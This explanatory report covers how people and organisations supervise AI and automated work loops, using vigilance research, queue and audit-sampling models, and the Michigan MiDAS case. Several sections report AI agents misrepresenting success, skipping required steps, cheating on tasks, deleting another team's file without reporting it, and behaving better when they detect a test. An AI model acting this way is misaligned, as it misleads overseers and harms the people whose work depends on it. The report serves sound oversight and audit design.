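At T-Tech, operators accepted 92% of the model's suggestions to transfer a chat, 87% of its suggested clicks on buttons and other controls, and 85% of its suggestions to close a chat, but only 51% of its written replies. Transferring a chat, like sorting mail by address, means choosing from a fixed list, usually with one right answer. Many different replies can be good, so an operator may reject a good suggestion because they prefer another. The difference in acceptance rates therefore probably overstates the difference in correctness.

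The software also struggled when it lacked information it needed. T-Tech's model couldn't see the photographs that customers attached or make phone calls, and operators sometimes knew about a service problem that wasn't on the screen. Limits like these accounted for an estimated 7% of the rejected suggestions. A better model alone would not fix this, because it would still lack the information. The company continued to require an operator to approve every important step for types of request with too few recorded examples.

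Closing a chat was the last step to lose its human check, even though operators accepted suggestions to close almost as often as suggested clicks. The decision depended on the consequences of an error as well as on accuracy. After a wrong transfer, the next operator can correct the mistake, but a customer whose chat is wrongly closed has to start again. About 20% of all rejected suggestions were attempts to close a chat when the operator saw more to do.

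For the same reason, the higher score for dangerous goods in SOP-Bench doesn't make that task safer to automate than transferring chats. At 96% accuracy, a warehouse that classified 10,000 products would get 400 wrong. If a quarter of those errors labeled a dangerous product as safe, 100 dangerous products would ship, and nobody who handled them later would have a reason to send them back.

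## How well people supervise a system that is usually right

A warehouse manager worried about mislabelled batteries might assign someone to watch the software classify products. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such arrangements often disappoint. She was writing about process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators. The operators then had to check that the system was working and take over when it wasn't.

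Bainbridge thought people were badly placed to supervise automated systems. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than a person, so the person can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Some plants made operators write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. An alarm can replace constant monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

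Taking over from an automated system during a fault is hard because the operator has had no time to prepare and their skills may have faded through disuse. In manually run plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The cases left to people are also harder than average, as the postal keyers found once machines were reading the easy envelopes.

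Office work is easier to pause than a flight, since a payment can usually wait a day. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive, and an automated loop that holds a doubtful invoice follows that advice. This doesn't solve the monitoring problem, because the loop doesn't flag a case it gets wrong with high confidence. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. The bookkeeping models did something similar when they invented entries to make their totals agree.

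### Attention over time

Bainbridge cited research by Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double steps. They detected fewer of these steps after the first half hour. A phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of experiments that followed.

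Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though its cause is still in dispute. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or more reluctant to report a doubtful one. They may also stop looking for a while, which Klein and Feltmate point out is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. The remedy depends on the cause. A lower threshold for reporting might help a clerk who is reluctant to report doubts, but it won't help one who is daydreaming.

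Signals in Mackworth's experiments disappeared if nobody saw them, whereas an invoice stays on the screen until the clerk moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for X-ray screening. Research on searching still images is therefore a closer match for much office review than Mackworth's work is.

### Rare errors

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same pattern with letters, driving hazards, luggage scans and mammograms. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

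Reviewers still missed fewer targets in total when targets were rarer. The figures imply about 3.5 missed targets per 100 images at the higher rate and 0.3 at the lower one. A more accurate loop can therefore let fewer errors through even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of them. But the review rule described earlier depends on the share of errors a reviewer misses, so a company can't measure that share on a batch full of errors and assume it will be the same when errors are rare.

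A confidence gate helps by concentrating errors in the escalated cases, so the people who review those cases find errors regularly. Someone checking the cases that passed would seldom find one.

People may miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches where 10% of displays contained a target with searches where 50% did, and concluded that mind wandering explained most of the misses. Other research suggests that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

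### Relying on the machine's advice

Reviewers often see the system's answer before they form their own. In a simulated flying task, Skitka and colleagues (1999) gave some participants an automated aid that occasionally failed to flag a problem. These participants relied on the aid instead of looking at the instruments. They missed 41% of the problems it didn't flag, while people working without the aid missed 3%, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026).

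Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on how people supervise automated systems in 2010. They distinguished between missing a problem because the system didn't flag it and following the system's advice when it is wrong. Experts and novices made both errors, and neither training nor instructions prevented them. People were most likely to neglect the automated task when other work competed for their attention, as it does in most offices.

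Language models produce the same kind of error. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time and took about 38 minutes. Those with GPT-4 got it right 70.6% of the time and took 31 minutes. A third group, given GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, got it right 60% of the time and took 26 minutes. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would probably solve that problem, but the experiment still measures how people treat a plausible wrong answer.

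Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

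Fatigue may not explain all of that drop, since people who get through many requests may be those who read less carefully to begin with. The evidence is also limited because the testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was explaining why it had replaced manual approval as the default for many users. Still, refusals were so rare that approving requests one by one offered little protection in this setting. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

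### Do reviewers relax, or learn to trust?

Approving more often is reasonable if the system has proved reliable. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to distinguish justified trust from habit by following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

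Comments per review fell from 1.01 in reviewers' earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Yu, Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were inspecting less, because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers usually have less to say about code they approve, so better code could have both raised approval rates and reduced comments. The study did not measure code quality, and all four main agents received updates during it. A second analysis of the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found no steady decline in how specific or constructive the comments were.

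The typical wait for a piece of code to be reviewed after submission also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests that reviewers had a growing backlog.

### When reviewers are a queue

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model what a backlog does. They treat a team of reviewers as a single server, like one till in a shop, with cases arriving at random. The average wait before work on a case begins is

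wait = arrival rate × average of the squared handling time ÷ (2 × share of time the team is free)

Squaring the handling time gives long cases extra weight, which is appropriate because one four-hour case delays everyone behind it more than four one-hour cases spread through the day. AI drafting can lower the average handling time while making long cases more common. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a case takes about an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, someone spends half an hour reviewing a draft, but in 15% of cases an error slips through and later takes an average of 2 hours 20 minutes to repair. The average time falls to 51 minutes, but the average squared time rises from 1.10 to about 1.63 hours squared.

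If a case arrives every two hours on average, the team is free half the time under the manual system. The wait is 0.5 × 1.10 ÷ (2 × 0.5), which is 0.55 hours, or 33 minutes. With AI the team is free 57.5% of the time, but the wait rises to 42 minutes. The table applies the formula to other arrival rates and adds the handling time.

| Cases arriving per hour | Wait, by hand | Wait, with AI | Wait plus handling, by hand | Wait plus handling, with AI |
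|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 minutes | 20 minutes | 74 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes | 93 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 0.7 | 77 minutes | 84 minutes | 137 minutes | 135 minutes |
| 0.9 | 297 minutes | 187 minutes | 357 minutes | 238 minutes |

Below about 0.76 cases an hour, AI lengthens the wait. But when handling time is included, the AI and manual systems take nearly the same total time over much of that range, so the slowdown in the paper's title is slight in its own example. In practice, a 15% cut in work per case brings almost no gain in speed unless the manual team is close to overload.

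The model's second result concerns how carefully people check. A minute spent on one draft delays every case behind it, so reviewing costs more when the queue is long. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a rational reviewer checks a draft only if its chance of being wrong exceeds

cost of an hour of review ÷ (errors found per hour of looking × loss from a missed error)

Suppose a reviewer takes half an hour on average to find an error when there is one (a rate of 2 per hour), and a missed error costs $400. If an hour of the reviewer's time costs $40 on a quiet day, drafts with more than a 5% chance of error are worth checking. If delays to other cases raise that cost to $160 on a busy day, the threshold rises to 20%. The reviewer then skips a draft with a 10% risk that they would have checked on the quiet day, and spends less time on each draft above the threshold.

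A manager who sees approvals rise in a busy month can't conclude that staff have become careless, because careful reviewers would also approve more when busy. Telling staff to concentrate won't shorten the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers in their model for illustration and did not fit them to a real team, so the model shows that congestion can reduce checking but not how often it does.

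### How much checking is worth doing

Lijo asks a related question about one person and one draft: how should checking change as AI improves? In the model, the chance of finding an error grows with the time spent looking, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. Checking is worthwhile only if the draft's error rate is above a break-even rate:

break-even rate = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)

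If an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but causes 600 minutes of later trouble when missed, checking breaks even at an error rate of 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time in minutes is 5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Actual error rate | Error rate the checker believes | Minutes spent looking | Drafts that go out with an error |
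|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 | 8.5% |

When an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the work gets faster but no more accurate, because a sensible checker uses the whole improvement to save time. Accuracy improves only when the AI is good enough that nobody needs to check it, or when checking takes less time. In the last row, the checker trusts the system too much. This appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors, which take far more than 12 minutes to fix.

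Lijo makes four predictions from this. Checking time should fall with the logarithm of the error rate. Errors that get through should stay level as AI improves. Making drafts easier to verify should reduce both errors and total time. Excessive trust should make work faster but worse.

The test of these predictions used AI reviewers, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial briefs containing nine figures and could look up one source line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so looking up all nine lines was worthwhile when the error rate exceeded 4.5%. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more on average as the rate rose, as predicted. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, rather than adjusting gradually.

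When drafts had a 30% error rate and the AI reviewer was told the truth, no errors got through. When it was told the rate was 3% instead, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Across these trials, whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A company that uses one AI to check another should therefore measure the first one's error rate itself and log how many lines the second one looks up.

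The prediction about level error rates went largely untested, because nine lookups always found the error. People may not behave as it predicts. In Wolfe's experiment, total misses fell as targets became rarer, though searching an image for a few seconds is very different from checking a brief.

### Experienced users of coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people change their supervision when they are free to choose. It covers the company's coding agent in late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent asked permission for each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

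Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have moved from approving each action to supervising the agent, without giving up control. Some evidence from Anthropic's own staff is consistent with a favourable interpretation. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled.

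The less favourable reading is that people became complacent and the extra interruptions don't make up for it. A new user can stop a bad action by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption. If each turn contains three permission requests and the user refuses 3% of them, about 9% of turns include a refusal, so new users might step in more often overall than experienced ones. Some interruptions also aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

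Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more input, and that some may only have changed a default they disliked. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it before their 750th session, which would raise the auto-approval rate among those who remain even if nobody changed their habits.

To tell which reading is right, researchers need to know which turns contained a serious mistake. Suppose 10 turns in 100 do, and new users interrupt 5 turns, 4 of which contain a mistake. If experienced users interrupt 9 turns and catch 8 mistakes, they supervise better. If they catch only 3 and the other 6 interruptions are about speed, they supervise worse even though they interrupt more. Researchers could measure this by planting harmless errors in real sessions and following the same people as they gain experience, counting refusals as well as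 interruptions. Anthropic's planted-command test had the right design for part of this, but Anthropic published the results by session length, not by the tester's experience. Coding is also an easy case for supervision because users can run the code and see if it works.

### Aids that researchers have tested

Planted errors can improve detection as well as measure it. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer. This method also increased false alarms.

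Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, repeated this with 102 students and also tried scattering the planted targets among the real ones. Each person searched 250 real displays, 10% of which had a target, with and without 50 extra trials. Both methods helped people find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. Later experiments suggested that planting targets works because people expect targets more often, but that it mainly helps them find targets resembling the planted ones. Planting duplicate invoices may therefore do little to help clerks spot payments charged to the wrong account.

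Airports already project fictitious weapons into luggage scans and tell the screener afterwards, but the benefit isn't guaranteed. In a simulated breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did no better than having two people screen each image. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, so reviewers need to learn promptly which errors were planted. Planted errors also add work. If a clerk checks 1,000 cases a day and 10 are wrong, raising the error rate to 10% takes 100 planted cases, which adds $200 a day at $2 per review.

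Hiding the machine's answer until the clerk has decided addresses over-reliance more directly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs that force people to think before accepting AI advice. In one, participants made their own decision first and could then revise it after seeing the advice. The 199 participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were shown the advice with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. Having clerks decide first also loses much of the time the software saves, because they have to work through each case from scratch. It makes most sense for a small share of cases or for those where a mistake could lose the most.

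The evidence for limiting caseloads is less direct. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in attention. The drop in refusals after 50 permission requests also suggests that limits could help, but Anthropic did not test whether a cap or a break would have prevented it. A cap on each reviewer's daily cases would also lengthen waits unless the company added reviewers or escalated fewer cases. In the queue example, the average wait already rises from 42 minutes to more than three hours when a team using AI goes from 0.5 to 0.9 cases an hour.

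## Checking by logs and samples after the fact

If a loop handles 10,000 cases a day and each approval takes three minutes, approving them all would take 500 hours of staff time a day. At that volume, a company has to check the loop's work after it acts. The company needs a record of each step, samples of finished cases, alarms for unusual totals, a way to reverse actions and a rule for when to stop the loop.

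Many people build automations without a human approval step. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform for connecting language models to email, databases and other services. In 68% of the templates, the model's output could lead to an outside action, such as sending an email, with no human step. Only 167 templates, or 2.8%, had a person approve something first. Public templates are often demonstrations, and a company may add an approval step when it adopts one. The researchers also counted only explicit approval steps, so they may have missed looser forms of control, such as saving a reply as a draft for someone to send.

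### Records of each step

A useful log records what the loop read, which version of the procedure it followed, each tool it used, what the tool returned and what the loop did next. With such a log, the company in the $45,000 invoice case could search for every invoice between $25,000 and $50,000 that the agent had approved since the policy changed, rather than correcting only those that somebody happened to notice.

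The log should come from the software that runs the tools, because an agent's own report can be wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the tests as converted.

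Logs also matter when the answer is right, because the agent may have skipped steps. Other models besides Kimi K2.5 took shortcuts on SOP-Bench's business identity checks. Schabert and Peters ran four models through 15,475 trials on SOP-Bench procedures. On the identity checks, 31% to 49% of right answers, depending on the model, came from runs that used fewer than half of the expected tools. A bank runs such checks to catch the rare applicant who is lying. If 99 applicants in 100 are honest, an agent that approves everybody without checking is 99% accurate but catches no fraud.

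Schabert and Peters then had a server release the instructions one step at a time instead of all at the start. The server waited for the agent to report the result of each step before releasing the next. On the identity checks, the share of right answers with skipped tools fell to 0–8%. Across 12 procedures, such answers fell from 2.1–4.5% of all trials to 0.2–0.3%.

The change lowered the three larger models' accuracy by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points and made each trial two to three times as expensive. Accuracy fell most on procedures with many branches, where an agent needs to look ahead. Some of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. On the identity checks, Kimi K2.5's right answers fell from 71 to 54 out of 90, but the number it reached using at least half of the expected tools rose from 37 to 54. A company that measured only outcomes would have concluded that the change made the agent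 worse.

Using half of the expected tools is a lenient standard. When the researchers required every expected tool, two of the larger models followed the procedure slightly less often under step-by-step release than before. The measure also recorded only which tools an agent called, not whether it used the results. An auditor therefore has to read some logs closely to catch, for example, an agent that looked up a supplier's risk flag and then ignored it.

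### Passing a check without doing the job

An agent can also satisfy a check by cheating. The security company Gray Swan measures how often this happens by running agents through 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the tracker's December 2026 launch.

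| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent was told to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check on free space would have recorded a success. Similarly, an agent told to clear an accounts department's exception queue could close cases without resolving them.

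The exact rates are uncertain. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not differ much from the models just above and below it. The rates also come from Gray Swan's scenarios, so a company can't assume that cheating will be equally common in its own loop.

Agents may behave better when they can tell they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. The work took only a couple of days and its author calls it very tentative, but it is a reason to audit real cases as well as test ones.

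### How many cases to sample

Suppose a loop gets a share p of its cases wrong and an auditor checks n cases at random. If errors are independent, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the auditor needs a sample large enough to bring that figure down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| True error rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Time at three minutes per case |
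|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,500 hours |

The required sample size depends on the error rate the audit must detect and hardly at all on the number of cases the loop handles. A sample of 299 invoices is about as informative when the loop handles a million as when it handles 10,000. Auditing a very large loop therefore takes little work if an error rate near 1% is tolerable, but far more if the company needs to know that fewer than one case in 10,000 is wrong.

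A loop can make many errors and still produce a clean sample. If an auditor checks 300 cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 1%, because a loop with that rate would produce a clean sample about one time in 20. At 10,000 cases a day, that rate would mean nearly 100 wrong cases. A loop with a 0.5% error rate would pass the same audit 22% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a clean sample of n cases rules out error rates above about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence.

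These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor misses one in five, a 1% error rate looks like 0.8%, and the sample has to grow from 299 to 373. If the auditor misses three in five, it has to grow to 748. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, as they are in a reliable loop.

A company can build up a large sample over time, for example by checking 300 cases a week for ten weeks. But the combined sample measures a single error rate only if the loop stayed the same throughout. After the model or procedure changes, earlier clean results are weak evidence about the current system.

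### When errors come in clusters

Errors with a shared cause make simple random samples less useful. Suppose 20 of a day's 10,000 invoices are in a foreign currency, and the loop converts all 20 wrongly. A random sample of 300 has about a 54% chance of missing all 20.

A stratified sample divides the cases into groups and checks some from each. If the company sorts its invoices into 60 groups by, for example, currency, supplier type and size, and checks five from each, it still checks only 300, but it is certain to include five foreign-currency invoices. Even if the loop converted only half of the 20 foreign-currency invoices wrongly, the chance that all five were correct would be less than 2%. To estimate the overall error rate, the company has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all cases, because this method checks a larger share of small groups than of large ones.

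The groups have to match how errors arise. If an auditor checks 30 invoices from each of ten suppliers, and the loop tends to get a supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong, the 300 checks provide only about as much information as ten. Finding no errors at those ten suppliers doesn't rule out a fault that affects a quarter of all suppliers. The sample should also cover different days and times, since a wrong tax rate entered on Tuesday won't appear in Monday's cases.

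Agents that share their work can spread errors to each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In another experiment in the paper, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. An auditor who finds a bad case should therefore check the agents that had access to it, and the company should remove it from any record those agents share.

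### Random samples and targeted checks

Auditors can find more errors per hour by looking where errors are likely, but they can't tell from those checks alone how common errors are overall. The US food-assistance programme SNAP shows why an organisation may want both targeted and random checks. Each month, states draw a random sample of households, re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate how much each state overpays and underpays. From October 2027, a state whose error rate is 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits, which could exceed a billion dollars a year. Many states are therefore adding targeted reviews to catch mistakes before payment.

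Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used the random-sample records to simulate three kinds of targeted review. In ordinary risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases and a reviewer searches chosen parts of the riskiest files. In AI-flagged review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies for the reviewer. In the combined method, the reviewer checks the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, then searches cases without flags.

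Of the 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above the 6% threshold, the combined method brought 26 below it, risk-based review 25 and AI flags alone 19. Where both the combined method and risk-based review got below the threshold, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

AI flags alone were not enough because a model can only flag errors that leave a trace in the file. If an applicant never mentioned a second job, the model has nothing to flag. Auditing an automated loop from its own logs has the same weakness, so some sampled cases need to be checked against outside evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier.

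The cost advantage comes largely from the assumptions, because the study did not test a real AI system. It assumed that 80% of flags point to real errors, that checking one takes five minutes and that reviewers correct 80% of the real ones. An hour of checking flags would then fix about 7.7 errors. Searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so an hour would fix three parts on average, even if all six contained errors. Chohlas-Wood varied these figures, and combined review stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions. The number of jurisdictions that AI flags alone could bring below 6% varied more, from 14 to 27, depending on which errors the AI could detect.

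### Separating duties

Accountants have long used separation of duties to stop one person from both making a bad payment and hiding it. One employee adds new suppliers, another approves invoices, a third sends payments and a fourth reconciles the bank statement. A clerk who invents a supplier would need help from colleagues to get the money. Employees also catch each other's honest mistakes, because each person sees a different part of the transaction.

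An automated loop can combine all four jobs. A company can separate them again by giving each part of the software its own permissions. The agent that pays invoices should not be able to change a supplier's bank details, edit the log or choose which cases the auditor sees.

An AI checker with separate permissions can still make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose the agent gets 200 of 10,000 invoices wrong, and the checker missed 10% of errors when the company tested it. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 20 errors get through. But if both run on the same model, they may misread the same invoices for the same reason. If the checker misses 60% of the agent's actual errors, 120 get through. The company might still believe the figure was 20, because it tested the checker on other kinds of errors. Catalini and colleagues warn of this kind of false confidence, but they don't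 measure how often AI systems share errors.

A company can measure how much the checker misses by having people examine a random sample of the cases it passed. The UK government's AI Security Institute did something similar for an AI monitor that looks for cheating in agents' transcripts. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on cheating they had identified by hand. They treat the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

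Using a different model as the checker may reduce shared errors, but both models can still accept the same forged invoice. Giving the checker different evidence, such as the warehouse's delivery record, addresses that problem. Where a fixed rule can do the check, using one also avoids repeating the model's mistakes.

### Alarms, reversals and stopping

Samples can be slow to reveal a sudden fault, so companies also set alarms on overall figures, such as the amount paid per day, the number of payments to each supplier and the share of cases the loop escalates. If a loop that normally escalates about 2,000 of its 10,000 daily cases escalates only 1,200 one day, the gate may have stopped working. Such an alarm covers every case at almost no cost, but it won't catch errors that cancel out or a single bad payment hidden in a large total, so it can't replace sampling.

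Finding an error helps most while someone can still undo it. Suppose a new fault causes errors in 1% of 10,000 daily cases. An auditor who checks 300 cases a day has about a 95% chance of finding one of the errors on the first day, after 100 wrong cases. An auditor who checks 30 a day needs ten days to have the same chance, and by then there are 1,000 wrong cases. If the cases are payments that the bank can recall for only one day, most of that money may be gone. A company that holds its payments until evening can avoid this by checking a sample in the afternoon.

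Public complaints about AI agents suggest that many mistakes are recoverable. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user-reported incidents. An AI classifier rated 41% as causing no real damage, 38% as recoverable losses, 17% as costly to recover from and 3% as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about serious incidents, so these shares don't show how often agents cause each kind of harm.

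A stopping rule sets in advance how many errors are too many, so that a busy manager doesn't have to decide whether a bad day matters. For example, a company that accepts an error rate of 0.2% could stop the loop whenever a daily sample of 300 contains three or more errors. At the accepted rate, chance alone would trigger a stop on about 2% of days. If the error rate rose to 2%, the rule would have a 94% chance of stopping the loop on the first day. At 1%, the chance would be 58% on the first day but about 92% within three days. For more serious errors, such as sending money to an account that no supplier owns, a single case should be enough to stop the loop.

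Of the 5,383 error-handling settings that Tang and colleagues counted in the n8n templates, only 111 were steps that halt the workflow and report an error. Builders far more often told the software to retry, carry on or produce some output anyway. A loop with those settings can keep acting after a failure, and people may not find out until the next audit.

A company that stops the loop also needs a way to handle the cases it would have processed. If no staff can take over 10,000 invoices, the company can let them wait for a day, but it needs to know which ones can't wait, such as those that would lose a discount or incur a penalty that evening. Whoever restarts the loop should first confirm the cause of the fault and use the log to correct the affected cases, then check a larger sample than usual for the first few days.

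## Automated decisions about people, and what the law requires

A company that loses money through a faulty loop has a reason to find the fault. That incentive is weaker when the loop decides whether someone gets a loan, a benefit or medical treatment, because much of the harm from a wrong decision falls on that person. Such decisions can look well suited to automation because they are numerous and follow written procedures.

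### When someone else pays for the error

The review rule described earlier compares the cost of a review with the expected loss from an error, so its result depends on whose losses the organisation counts. Suppose 5% of patients appeal when an insurer wrongly refuses a $5,000 claim, and each appeal costs the insurer $200 to handle. A wrong refusal then costs the insurer $10 on average. If a review costs $2 and the reviewer misses one error in five, the insurer would check a refusal only if it had more than a 25% chance of being wrong. Counting the patient's $5,000 loss would lower that threshold to 0.05%. Wrong refusals may be profitable for the insurer, since it keeps the $5,000 whenever the patient doesn't appeal.

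Appeals are also a poor measure of how often an automated system is wrong. If an insurer's system refuses 10,000 claims and 1,000 of those refusals are wrong, but only 5% of those 1,000 patients appeal, the insurer sees 50 successful appeals and may conclude that its error rate is 0.5% instead of 10%. Someone who has just lost a job or fallen ill may not understand the letter or know how to contest it, whereas a supplier who is owed money has an accounts department to chase it.

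### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to identify fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. The program compared weekly claims with wage records, many of which covered a whole quarter. According to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency averaged wages over the quarter and used the result as evidence that people had worked in weeks when they reported no wages.

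Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and truthfully reports no earnings for the other eight weeks. Her average is $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $4,000 of wages.

In most cases the program then found fraud and set the penalty with no person involved. Michigan's penalties were four times the supposed overpayment, the highest in the country, and the state collected them by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds, according to the news site Government Technology.

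The agency later re-examined every unappealed fraud finding from the period. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. The last column is calculated from its percentages.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
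| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

News stories often give a higher figure, 93%, from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had reversed 20,965 of the first 22,427 findings it checked.

The state had wrongly accused the people in the reversed cases of fraud, but a reversal doesn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The Talent Investment Agency says that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended fraud. An earlier progress report gives a different impression. Among 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had worked on, 72% involved averaged wages, and the agency found no overpayment in another 5%. The two statements cover different groups of cases, so both could be accurate.

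MiDAS lacked an independent check, one of the properties of a task that suits full automation. A quarterly total can't show which weeks someone worked, and no wage record can show whether a false statement was deliberate. Michigan had removed the step in which a person investigated before the decision, asking the employer for weekly wages and the claimant for an explanation. During the later review, the agency reversed a finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to do. If the agency had applied that rule from the start, missing evidence would have counted in the claimant's favour.

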